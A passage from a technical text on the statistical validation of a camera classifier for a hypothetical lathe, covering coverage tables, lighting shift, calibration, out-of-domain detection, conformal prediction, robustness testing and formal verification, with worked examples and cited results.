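| Light at the part | 800 to 1,200 lux | Light sensor beside the camera |
| Lens | At least 90% of original contrast | Photograph of a printed mark at the start of each shift |
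| Surface | Coolant on less than 10% of the visible face | Inspection of sampled parts |
| Supplier | Two named foundries | Batch number |
| Position | Flange up, turned by less than 10° | Gauge in the loading station |
| Contents | One part, of type A, B, C or D | Production order and operator's check |

If the developers store the lux reading and the batch number with every photograph, they can later sort the test results by lighting and batch. Without these records, they would have to guess the lighting from the picture.

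### A coverage table for the lathe

A coverage table has a row, or cell, for each condition in the operating domain and gives the number of test images and errors there. Suppose the lathe's developers sort their 4,000 images by lighting. The four types are equally common in each row, and the classifier read no D as A in any of them:

| Lighting | Images | Errors | Accuracy | D parts | Upper bound on D read as A |
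|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lamps on, day shift | 2,400 | 2 | 99.9% | 600 | 0.50% |
| Both lamps on, night shift | 1,500 | 2 | 99.9% | 375 | 0.80% |
| One lamp out | 100 | 8 | 92.0% | 25 | 11.3% |
| All | 4,000 | 12 | 99.7% | 1,000 | 0.30% |

Eight of the 12 errors come from photographs taken with a lamp out, which make up a fortieth of the images. These errors barely affect the overall accuracy because the developers took so few such photographs. When a lamp fails in production, however, the camera photographs every part that way until someone replaces the lamp.

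The last column matters more for safety. With only 25 D parts photographed under one lamp, a test with no dangerous errors rules out only dangerous error rates above 11.3%, or about one event every three hours. The builder can collect more images under one lamp or, probably at lower cost, remove that condition from the operating domain and make the lathe stop when a lamp fails.

The conditions also occur in combination. Three kinds of lighting, three surface states, two suppliers and two cameras make 36 combinations. If the 1,000 D parts were spread evenly, each combination would have about 28 parts and a bound of about 10%. A bound of 0.30% for every combination requires 36,000 D results, and the lathe would need 500 days of continuous production to supply that many different parts.

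The developers can shorten this by staging the conditions. If they take 1,000 D parts from each supplier and photograph every part under all 18 combinations of lighting, surface and camera, each cell contains 1,000 different parts. They need 2,000 parts instead of 36,000, which is 28 days of production. However, coolant brushed on by hand may not look like coolant from the machine, so they should compare some staged images with real ones.

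### What a change of lighting does to industrial models

*Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (2023) criticized existing industrial datasets for leaving out shifts between training and test images. The machine-vision company MVTec has since created such shifts in its public dataset MVTec AD 2, which covers eight inspection tasks with more than 8,000 images (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, 2025). One part of the test data shows scenes under regular lighting, and another shows the same scenes under varied lighting, so a difference in score between them is mostly due to the light. The models tested on the dataset are anomaly detectors, which learn from images of good products and mark whatever looks different.

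The main measure, AU-PRO, reflects how much of each real defect the model marks while the share of good pixels it marks by mistake stays below a limit. Heckler-Kram and colleagues found that even the best methods averaged below 60%. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) gives results with a strict limit of 5% on wrongly marked pixels:

| Model | Regular lighting | Varied lighting |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientAD-S | 30.8% | 19.2% |
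| INP-Former, default setting | 34.5% | 28.5% |
| INP-Former, simplified setting | 37.1% | 34.0% |

The models used different image sizes and training settings, so their scores are best compared across each row. EfficientAD-S lost over a third of its score, and the simplified INP-Former lost less than a tenth. *SuperAD* (2025) reports a loss of 51.1% for another method, MSFlow. The effect of a new lamp therefore depends heavily on the model, and the lathe's developers cannot rely on a figure from somebody else's experiment.

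*Reproducing INP-Former* reports that the default model scored 99.7% at separating good from defective images on the older MVTec AD dataset, but only 63.4% on MVTec AD 2, where guessing would give 50%. Most of that drop isn't due to lighting, because even under regular light the model scored only 68.2% on the newer dataset, compared with 64.2% in underexposed images and 69.3% in overexposed ones. The new objects and defects probably account for most of it.

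The breakdown by lighting also shows how few images each cell of a coverage table can contain. Each product had 15 defective and 4 to 12 good images per lighting condition, and the results come from a single training run. For vials, one change of lighting raised the score from 82.7% to 94.7%, which may be a real improvement or may be chance, given so few images.

Conditions other than lighting also matter. In *Kaputt* (2025), detectors of the kind that excel on the older dataset scored at most 56.96% on images in which the items and their positions vary.

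### A validation pipeline from aircraft engineering

In *Towards certification*, Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues (2024) propose a more formal set of checks, which grew out of a collaboration with Airbus. The ten steps cover the data, the split, the training, the overall error, the distribution of errors, errors by input, errors by output, explanation, improvement, and the uncertainty of each prediction. Their example is a network that takes 26 inputs, such as loads, and predicts how close a piece of fuselage is to each of six kinds of structural failure.

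To check the split, they sort the training data into cells, one for each combination of categories such as position on the aircraft, and then sort the test data into the same cells. The example has about 800 cells. The split fails if more than 5% of test points have a combination that never occurs in training. A statistical test also compares how the two sets are spread over the cells.

Within each cell, one check measures the distance from every test point to its nearest training point and compares it with the usual distances among training points. A test point that is unusually close is nearly a copy of a training point and makes the test too easy. One that is unusually far away lies where the network has little training data. At least 95% of test points must be neither unusually close nor unusually far.

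The later steps look for errors that an average hides. On about a million test points, the example network reached an $R^2$ of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Yet a few predictions were far off, and some of them dangerously underestimated the risk of failure. Lacasa and colleagues sorted the errors by stringer (a lengthwise stiffener in the fuselage) and found that they were much more widely scattered at four positions than at the rest, a local problem like the row with one lamp out.

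With 26 inputs, the errors can be sorted by about 67 million ($2^{26}$) different sets of inputs. Lacasa and colleagues suggest asking experts which sets to try first, or shuffling the values of one input at a time across the test data to see which input most affects the network.

The pipeline would help at the lathe, with two reservations. Lacasa and colleagues demonstrate it on tables of numbers, and distances between photographs are harder to interpret because moving a part by a millimetre changes thousands of pixels. More importantly, the split check compares the test data only with the training data, so it would not reveal that both sets lack images with coolant. The builder should therefore also compare the test set with a month of production records, cell by cell.

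In the last step, Lacasa and colleagues calculate several intervals for the uncertainty of a prediction and wrongly call their overlap the most conservative choice. The overlap is never wider than the narrowest interval, so it will miss the true value at least as often as that interval does.

### Does a new environment still fit the verified model?

Suppose the builder finishes all these checks and then installs the lathe in a second factory. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) offer a way to estimate whether the earlier results still apply. They divide the possible states of a machine into tiles, record the vision system's outputs in each tile, and calculate a confidence interval for the frequency of each output. A program then finds the lowest probability of safe behaviour consistent with these intervals.

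The method collects reports in the new environment, together with the true states. It uses their counts to calculate a probability distribution over the new frequencies, then draws random samples from that distribution. The conformance confidence for that tile is the share of samples that fall inside the old intervals.

For the lathe, the true part type takes the place of the tile, and the intervals surround the cells of the confusion matrix. Take only the dangerous cell, with an old interval from 0 to 0.30%. If the builder checks $n$ D parts at the second factory and finds no dangerous error, and treated all mixes of the four answers as equally likely beforehand, the confidence is

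$$1-(1-0.003)^{n+3}$$

This value is 27% after 100 parts and 95% after 1,000, so a low value can result from too little data as well as from a changed environment. Even a perfect match would only extend the 0.30% bound to the second factory, and that bound is still 9,000 times the limit.

Peper and colleagues tested how well the method detects a shift in a simulation where a vehicle-like agent has to reach a point that it can locate only roughly. In four runs without a shift, the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten runs with a shift it was 0.0000, but the agent's success rate in those runs had already fallen from 100% to about 50% or less. A similar failure in production, such as a lathe throwing every second D part, would be obvious without statistics. They left out smaller shifts because they could not determine whether these lay outside the model, so the method's value for detecting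 subtle changes is unproven.

The figure for the whole system is the median over all tiles, which Peper and colleagues chose because tiles with little data would drag down the minimum. The median is a bad choice for the lathe because it stays high if types A, B and C still conform and D doesn't. The builder should look at the D row alone.

### Conditions nobody listed

A coverage table can omit conditions that nobody thought to include as columns. For example, low sun through a roof window might draw a bright stripe across the parts for two weeks each winter. If nobody has thought of this, the affected images count as "both lamps on, day shift", and they are too rare to change that row's accuracy. The aeronautical check has the same limit, because it finds missing combinations of known categories but cannot add a category. The conformance method can detect an unlisted cause through its effect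 on the error rates, but only if the builder happens to collect labelled parts during those two weeks.

Operators and maintenance staff can add to the list of conditions, because they know about things like sunlight and how often a lens gets dirty. The builder can also draw production images at random and ask someone to look for conditions that aren't in the table. If 1,000 randomly chosen images of D parts show nothing new, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that unlisted conditions affect less than 0.30% of D parts, as long as production stays the same. This check covers only changes that a person can see, and a network may react to others.

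That 0.30% is also far too high. The classifier might label every D part in an unlisted condition as A, so the share of such parts would have to stay below one in three million, and confirming that would again take nine million images. Even if a low confidence score or a later drift alarm revealed some of these parts, the lathe would still need a way to stay safe when the classifier is wrong for a reason nobody foresaw.

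## Why the model's confidence is not a safety margin

Requiring a high confidence score doesn't ensure that the lathe stays within its limit of one dangerous error in three million D parts. Its developers may suggest running A's program only when the classifier gives A a score of at least 0.99. But a score of 0.99 doesn't establish that the chance of error is 1%, and even a true 1% would be far above the limit.

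### How a score of 0.99 arises

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_i}$ shows that only the gaps between the network's raw outputs matter:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq i} e^{-(z_i-z_j)}}$$

Suppose the lathe handled only types A, C and D, and the outputs for one image were 6, 1 and 0.5. Their exponentials are 403.4, 2.7 and 1.6, which total 407.8 before rounding, so A's score is 403.4/407.8, or 0.99. If the outputs were −4, −9 and −9.5, A would again score 0.99 because the gaps between the outputs would be the same. Low outputs might indicate that the image resembles none of the types, but softmax would remove that information.

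Softmax divides a total of 1 among the four listed types, so the highest score is always at least 0.25, even for a heavy part of the unlisted type E. Such a part gets a score of 0.99 if one of the model's outputs before softmax is 5.7 higher than each of the others.

### What calibration measures

Developers can check whether the scores match the results. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

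$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the classifier's answer, $Y$ the true type and $\hat{P}$ the score.

A finite test cannot check every value of $p$, so developers group the answers into bins by score. In each bin $B_m$ they compare the average score with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

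$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share right in } B_m - \text{average score in } B_m\bigr|$$

Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, but three unequal ones are enough for an example. Suppose the 4,000 answers in the lathe's test had these scores:

| Score | Answers | Average score | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or higher | 3,900 | 0.998 | 3,896 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
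| 0.75 to 0.95 | 80 | 0.90 | 76 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Below 0.75 | 20 | 0.60 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The ECE is low, at 0.975 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.005 × 0.20, or about 0.3%, but a network that gave every answer a score of 1 would do equally well, because 99.7% of its answers would be right. An accurate classifier with high scores almost always has a low ECE.

A low ECE also reveals little about any one part. A classifier that gave every answer a score of 0.997 would have an ECE of zero on this test. But it would give the same score to a clean D part and one covered in coolant, so the operator would learn nothing from the score about the part in the chuck.

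The ECE also does not distinguish dangerous errors from costly ones. The imagined classifier that labels 12 D parts as A could have the same table. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest a stricter measure, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.20 here. That figure depends on only 20 answers, and it also counts every kind of error alike.

Suppose the builder wanted to rely on calibrated scores alone. The lathe runs A's program about 19 times an hour, so fewer than one in 19 million of these parts may be a D. If every wrong A answer were a D, the average score for A answers would have to be at least 0.99999995. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994, which is too low. To check such a score, the developers would need about 57 million A answers without a dangerous error. This is the same as the nine-million-part test, but counted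 in A answers instead of D parts.

### Temperature scaling

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of the time were often overconfident. A small network of an older design had average confidence scores close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence scores were much too high. Most of the models in the study had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4% to 10%.

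One explanation for overconfidence is that training reduces a loss that keeps falling as the score of the right answer approaches 1. Once the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising the scores. In one network, this made the scores worse on test images even as the error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

The standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides every raw output by the same number $T$ before softmax:

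$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Developers keep the weights fixed and choose the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on the validation split. With $T = 2$, the outputs 6, 1 and 0.5 become 3, 0.5 and 0.25, and A's score falls from 0.99 to 0.87. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, adjusting $T$ alone reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

The 2017 figures don't describe every network today. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, trained two kinds of network on images from a prototype industrial sorting machine. A small convolutional network had ECEs between 0.44% and 1.51%, and a compact transformer (a newer design) had ECEs between 3.10% and 4.75%. But a well-calibrated network may become less so when conditions change. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a 2019 study in which both accuracy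 and calibration got worse under distribution shift.

Temperature scaling also never changes which type has the highest score, so the lathe's confusion matrix would stay the same and every part would spin at the same speed. The scaling matters only if the machine acts differently when a score is low.

### High scores far from the training images

A low score would be most useful for an image unlike anything in the training set, but networks often give such images high scores. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this can happen in networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

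Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within a region each output changes at a constant rate along any straight line. Multiplying all of an image's pixel values by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves the input along a straight line. Beyond some value of $\alpha$, the input stays in one region, and the output that rises fastest gains steadily on the others. If it gains 0.5 on each of the other three outputs with every equal step in $\alpha$, then 12 steps after a tie it leads by 6 and its score is above 0.99. After 20 steps, its score is 0.9999.

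The theorem states that for almost every input $x$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a factor $\alpha$ such that some class scores at least $1-\varepsilon$ on the scaled input $\alpha x$. It requires only that no two outputs change in exactly the same way within a region, a condition trained networks almost always meet. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the gap between outputs by $T$ only means that a larger $\alpha$ is needed to reach the same score.

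The theorem doesn't apply directly to camera images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values have a maximum. They therefore scaled up random noise until the network's score reached 99.9%, then forced the values back into the valid range. Ordinary networks still gave 98.7% to 99.9% of these images a score above 95%, depending on the training data.

A less artificial test used real photographs. A network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains images of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, gave photographs of house numbers an average top score of 0.80, although none of its ten classes could be right. Its average top score on CIFAR-10 test images was 0.95.

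Hein and colleagues then trained the network to give equal scores to all classes on noise images, including the nearby variants with the highest scores. The average score for house numbers fell to 0.26, and accuracy on the original task didn't drop. But for CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training images, the average stayed at 0.76. The method works best on images that are clearly different from the training images, but a type E part at the lathe might look very much like a type A part.

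*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes a different remedy, an extra class whose score exceeds the others as the input moves away from the training data. It proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data, which answers the theorem. But this remedy, too, offers little protection against an unlisted part that resembles a listed one.

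Systematic searches also find meaningless images that receive high scores. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) used a verifier, a program that searches a whole range of inputs for any that break a stated rule. The rule was that a classifier of handwritten digits should have low confidence whenever it answers 0 or, in a second search, 9. When any image was allowed, the verifier found noise that resembled no digit but received high confidence.

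Abu Zaid and colleagues then restricted the search to unusual but recognisable digits, and the verifier found some that also had high confidence. These cases matter more for the lathe, because odd-looking parts will reach the camera more often than noise. The experiment was small, with images of only 10 × 10 pixels. Its confidence values aren't softmax scores, because Abu Zaid and colleagues calculated them from the raw outputs.

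### Rejecting parts with low scores

Scores can still help separate doubtful answers from good ones. The machine can hold every part that scores below a threshold for a person to identify. *ProtoAnomalyNCD* (2025) adds such a threshold to an industrial inspection model to reject unknown objects.

For the lathe, suppose the scores in the test led to these results:

| Hold parts with scores below | Parts held | Errors among the rest | Accuracy of the rest | Parts held per hour |
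|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0 | 12 | 99.70% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 8 | 99.80% | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 99.90% | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 400 | 2 | 99.94% | 6 |

The last column assumes that the lathe holds all types at the same rate. Holding the first 20 parts removes four errors, while holding the last 300 removes only two. Whether six interruptions an hour are acceptable depends on who has to deal with them. Since only A's program is dangerous, the builder could apply the threshold only to A answers, which would cut the interruptions to about a third.

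This is a worthwhile improvement in quality, but the evidence about the dangerous error hasn't changed. No D part was read as A in any row of the table, so the upper bound is 0.30% with or without the threshold. If the true rate were that high, the threshold would have to catch all but one in 9,000 of these errors to meet the limit.

To demonstrate that with 95% confidence, the developers would need about 27,000 D parts that the classifier reads as A, and the threshold would have to catch every one. Their test produced no such misreadings. If the classifier reads 0.30% of D parts as A, they would have to photograph nine million D parts to collect 27,000 misreadings.

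A confidence threshold is likely to miss some misclassified parts, because the change that causes the wrong answer also raises its score. If a film of coolant makes the network classify a D part as an A, it does so by raising A's output relative to D's.

### Detectors for unknown parts

An out-of-domain detector is a separate calculation that estimates whether an image is of a kind the network was trained on. Some detectors use only the network's final scores, while others use signals from its earlier layers, which can contain information that softmax discards.

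Krumpl and colleagues compared 22 detectors on their industrial dataset, which has over 3.1 million images of 444 kinds of small objects, mostly foods. They trained networks on four sorting tasks, such as telling 12 varieties of wheat apart, and then showed them objects from outside the task. They set each detector to accept 99% of the known objects, because a factory can rarely afford to reject 5% of its good products. The table gives the share of unknown images that three of the detectors wrongly accepted:

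| Detector | Other foods | Non-food objects | Unrelated photographs | Simulated camera and data faults | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 88% | 83% | 76% | 80% | 81% |
| Softmax score after temperature scaling | 84% | 78% | 71% | 76% | 77% |
| GRAM, which uses earlier layers | 55% | 37% | 0% | 2% | 23% |

These same networks had ECEs below 5%, so their scores were fairly reliable for the kinds of objects they were trained on, yet a threshold on the score accepted four out of five unknown images. Calibration on known parts is therefore no evidence that the classifier will detect an unknown one.

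GRAM had the best average of the 22 detectors. It accepted almost none of the unrelated photographs and few of the simulated faults, so a detector like it could be a good way to notice that the lathe's camera has failed. At 60 parts an hour, accepting 99% of known parts would mean one false alarm about every 100 minutes.

GRAM did much worse on objects that resembled the known ones, and some of its mistakes are hard to explain. In a task with seven kinds of almond product, it accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts as known, even at a setting that rejected 5% of the known objects. Krumpl and colleagues conclude that reliable detection remains unsolved, and larger networks gave no clear advantage.

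Suppose one heavy type E part a month gets into the lathe's supply during continuous production, and the classifier labels each one as A. To stay within $10^{-6}$ events an hour, the detector could miss at most about one E in 1,400. GRAM, tested on foods, missed more than half of the similar objects. The lathe's detector might do better on its parts, but the improvement would have to be very large.

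### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible types and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) describes the split version as the most common for image classification. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain how it works:

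1. Set aside $n$ labelled calibration images that played no part in training, and choose a permitted error rate $\alpha$.
2. For each image, calculate 1 minus the softmax score of the true type, so that a large value means a bad mistake.
3. Sort these values from smallest to largest and let $\hat{q}$ be number $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ in the list, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new part, return every type whose softmax score is at least $1-\hat{q}$.

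The set $C(X)$ for a new image $X$ with true type $Y$ then satisfies

$$\Pr\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

provided that the calibration images and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order of the $n+1$ examples is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition, though Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that independence is more than the proof needs. The guarantee holds even for a bad network, which simply gets larger sets.

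The lathe could run A's program only when the set contains A and not D, and hold the part when the set is, for example, {A, D}. This rule is more principled than a threshold of 0.99, and a 99.9% guarantee sounds strong.

The probability, however, is an average over all parts and over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. At 60 parts an hour, 99.9% coverage allows 0.06 wrong sets an hour, and they could all be for D parts. The set would then omit D for 2% of D parts, and the lathe could throw one about every 17 hours. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (2026) warns that average coverage can lead to rare labels being "essentially ignored".

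Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version that calibrates each class separately, so the developers can require 99.9% coverage among D parts alone. That still allows the set to omit D for one D part in 1,000, or about one every 333 hours, which is 3,000 times the target rate. Some of the wrong sets might be {B} or {C}, which the chuck can tolerate, but the guarantee doesn't distinguish them from {A}.

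With 1,000 D parts for calibration, step 3 selects the largest value in the list, so the threshold is the lowest D score of any D part. The developers used the same rule, which guaranteed their zero in the test, and it has the same 0.30% bound here.

The developers could ask for a stricter guarantee by setting $\alpha$ to $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$. The position that step 3 calls for would then be past the end of the list unless there were at least three million D parts. With fewer, the method could meet the guarantee only by including D in every prediction set, and the lathe would never run A's program. Even with three million, the guarantee would hold only on average. By Angelopoulos and Bates's formula for how coverage varies between calibration sets, about 37% of calibration sets would leave the lathe above its limit.

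All these figures assume exchangeability. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) names it as the only condition the method needs, but a factory breaks it whenever it changes a lamp or a foundry after calibration. Angelopoulos and Bates show how to restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration images that resemble the new conditions. This works only if the developers know how much more common each kind of image has become and the relationship between image and type stays the same. Weighting does not help with a type E part, because its true type cannot appear in any prediction set.

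Conformal methods for industrial images have similar limits. *Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) cautions that coverage guarantees alone are often inadequate and that the prediction sets can be too conservative. It also describes a visual inspection system by Saboury and Uyguroglu (2025) that flags an image as abnormal if a network reconstructs it badly, with a conformal threshold to limit false alarms on normal images. A similar detector at the lathe could be guaranteed to stop for at most 1% of good parts as long as conditions don't change, but the guarantee would not limit how many unlisted parts it accepts.

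## What robustness tests, formal proofs and explanations add

Developers can also learn about a classifier without counting its errors on a sample. They can darken a photograph until the class changes, prove that no tiny change to the photograph alters the class, or map the pixels that the classification depends on. These methods can help the lathe's builder set limits for the camera and find faults in the network, but they don't show that the network classifies fewer than one in three million D parts as A.

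### Changing the photograph in steps

In a robustness test, developers change their test photographs by a measured amount, run them through the classifier again, and increase the amount until the predicted class changes. They can darken or blur the image, rotate it, or cover part of it. They need no new labels, because a darkened photograph of a D part still shows a D part. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes this as metamorphic testing, in which the tester states in advance how the outputs for two related inputs should compare and counts any violation as a fault.

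The test is quick to run. Six levels of brightness, five of blur, seven angles and four covered areas make 840 versions of each photograph. For 1,000 D parts that is 840,000 images, which take about 23 hours at a tenth of a second each. The images still show only 1,000 different parts, so the 0.30% bound on the dangerous error doesn't improve.

Accuracy can fall quickly. *RobustDefect-LLM* tested its steel inspection model with blur, brightness changes and noise, applying each to an image with a probability of 70%:

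| Intensity | Blur radius | Brightness change | Noise (standard deviation, pixel scale 0 to 1) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | None | 99.26% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 pixels | Up to 12% | 0.06 | 87.78% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 pixels | Up to 24% | 0.12 | 38.52% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 pixels | Up to 36% | 0.18 | 33.70% |

The paper presents this as a stress test, not as evidence of robustness in a factory. Because the test combined three changes, it doesn't show which one lowered performance. A builder who wants to set a limit on lamp brightness has to vary brightness alone first, then combine it with the other changes.

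In a robustness test, the developers should also record which class the answers change to. *EMFE* (2026) reports such a test on a classifier that looks for malaria parasites in blood cells and is normally right 94.3% of the time. Reducing the brightness to 70% made almost no difference, but reducing the contrast to 70% cut the accuracy to 51.5%, because the classifier then labelled nearly every cell as infected. At the lathe, labelling nearly every part as D would only slow production, but labelling nearly every part as A would be dangerous.

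### Turning the result into a camera tolerance

Suppose the lathe's developers multiply every pixel value in their 1,000 photographs of D parts by a brightness factor and get these results:

| Brightness factor | Read as D | Read as B or C | Read as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 997 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 997 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 995 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 990 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 961 | 38 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 720 | 110 | 170 |

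The first dangerous error appears at 0.6, so the builder might set the limit at 0.8, two steps earlier. The lathe's written operating domain permits 800 to 1,200 lux. If the developers took their photographs at 1,000 lux and pixel values fall in proportion to the light, a factor of 0.8 corresponds to 800 lux. Many cameras lengthen the exposure in dim light, which breaks this proportion, so the builder should fix the exposure, photograph some D parts at 800 lux and compare the pixel values with the simulated ones. The installation must then maintain at least 800 lux, which the light sensor beside the camera can check.

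Acceptable limits can also be set before testing. AIMOS, a testing tool developed by the French research institute CEA-List, generates test cases from common changes such as rotation and added noise, according to *CAISAR* (2022). CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* describes its use on photographs of rear-axle welds from the car maker Renault. The testers varied focus and exposure, checked whether several models still gave accurate results within the predetermined limits, and ranked the models by stability. A ranking helps a factory choose a model, but even the most stable one may not be stable enough.

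Camera placement also needs a tolerance. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) tests three levels of darkening and three of zooming out, because lighting and camera position often vary uncontrolled on inspection lines. In one test, each image is given a random condition, because a detector in use normally applies the same threshold to every image. If the lathe's developers set a threshold for D's score, they should also test it on images with randomly mixed conditions, because a threshold chosen on bright images may fail on dark ones.

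Zooming out can also change the right answer. Suppose a D part looks like an A part that is 15% larger. If someone mounts the camera 15% too far away, a D will look exactly like a correctly photographed A, and no classifier can distinguish them using the image alone. The handout *Robustness assessment of deep neural networks*, from IFA, the German accident insurers' research institute, describes perturbations ranging from microscopic ones to those that alter an image's meaning. It concludes that designers can reduce the remaining ambiguity only at the level of the whole system, for example with additional sensors.

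Simulated changes also differ from real ones. Multiplying all pixel values by 0.8 darkens the image evenly, while a failed lamp leaves one side in shadow. Rotating a photograph turns the reflections along with the part, which doesn't happen when someone turns the part under a fixed lamp. The test also doesn't cover values between the steps, so a classifier that classifies a photograph correctly at 0.8 and 0.7 could still misclassify it at 0.75.

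### Proving that no small change alters the class

Formal verification can cover the values between the steps, because a verifier checks a whole range of inputs at once. The usual property is local robustness. For an image $x$ with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a small distance $\varepsilon$, the network is locally robust if

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{Class}(x') = \text{Class}(x)$$

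for every image $x'$. No pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, but all of them may change at once and in any pattern. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which presents one such verifier, calls this work "formal validation", though in engineering terms it is verification.

A tiny network shows how a proof works. It has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2)$$

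The first neuron is the output for D and the second is the output for A. For an image with $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, they give 1.0 and 0.2, so the answer is D. To find out whether a small change could turn it into A, the verifier replaces each pixel value with an interval and calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron can reach:

| Quantity | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.25$ |
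|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| $x_2$ | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.15 to 0.65 |
| $h_1$ (D) | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| $h_2$ (A) | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.7 |
| Lowest possible lead of D over A | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 |

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, D always leads by at least 0.4, which proves the property. For $\varepsilon = 0.25$, D still always leads, but the calculation is inconclusive because it combines the lowest value of $h_1$ with the highest value of $h_2$. The first requires $x_1$ to be 0.35 and the second requires it to be 0.85, and no image has both.

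The verifier can settle the question by splitting it into two cases. If $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$, the lead is $(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$, which is at least 0.3. Otherwise $h_2$ is zero and the lead is at least 0.5. D leads in both cases, so the property holds for $\varepsilon = 0.25$ too.

Real verifiers combine these two steps. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes how PyRAT calculates bounds with intervals and more precise shapes, and splits cases where necessary. The true outputs always lie within these bounds. For networks built from ReLU units, like the two neurons above, PyRAT always reaches a yes or no answer given enough time.

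The main drawback of formal verification is computing time, because the number of cases to check can double each time the verifier splits the problem. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the computation required by Reluplex, an early verifier, grows exponentially with the size of the network. The verifier PyRAT accepts convolutional networks and transformers, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), so for a camera classifier the size of the network is probably a bigger obstacle than its type.

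### A fault detector for satellites

*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) applies such proofs to a realistic system that monitors reaction wheels, the spinning disks that turn a satellite, and classifies signs of wear by type and urgency. An ordinary program condenses measurements of speed and friction into histograms. Two neural networks with only 10 hidden neurons each then classify two of the four types of anomaly.

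The networks were small enough for the verifier, Marabou, to reach a definite result every time. Longuet and colleagues could not verify the whole algorithm, because the program that runs before the networks was not suitable for formal analysis. Instead, they disturbed each recording 10 times, drew an envelope around the resulting histograms, and used Marabou to check whether every histogram inside it would receive the original class.

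The proof is exact for the envelope, but the envelope is estimated from 10 disturbances, and an eleventh might produce a histogram outside it. Using 100 disturbances widened the envelope by only about 2% and took nine times as long, so Longuet and colleagues settled for 10. The same problem would arise at the lathe if a program cropped and resized each photograph before classification, because a proof about the network alone would not cover that program.

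The proofs did find weaknesses. In one case, noise of 0.5% of the signal's amplitude was enough for Marabou to find a histogram with a different urgency level. Scaling the measurements by more than 2% strongly affected the classes. The results were better when Longuet and colleagues asked only whether the network would still detect the anomaly, whatever its urgency. The lathe's developers could similarly settle for proving that, for a D part, the classifier's output for D stays above its output for A, without proving that it always reads the part as D.

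Longuet and colleagues also looked for conditions that would guarantee a class for any histogram that meets them, even one far from a known example. For one type of anomaly, they found such conditions for three of the four classes, using limits on the histogram's shape and weighted sum. They found none for the remaining class or for any class of the other anomaly.

### Why the proof does not cover the next part

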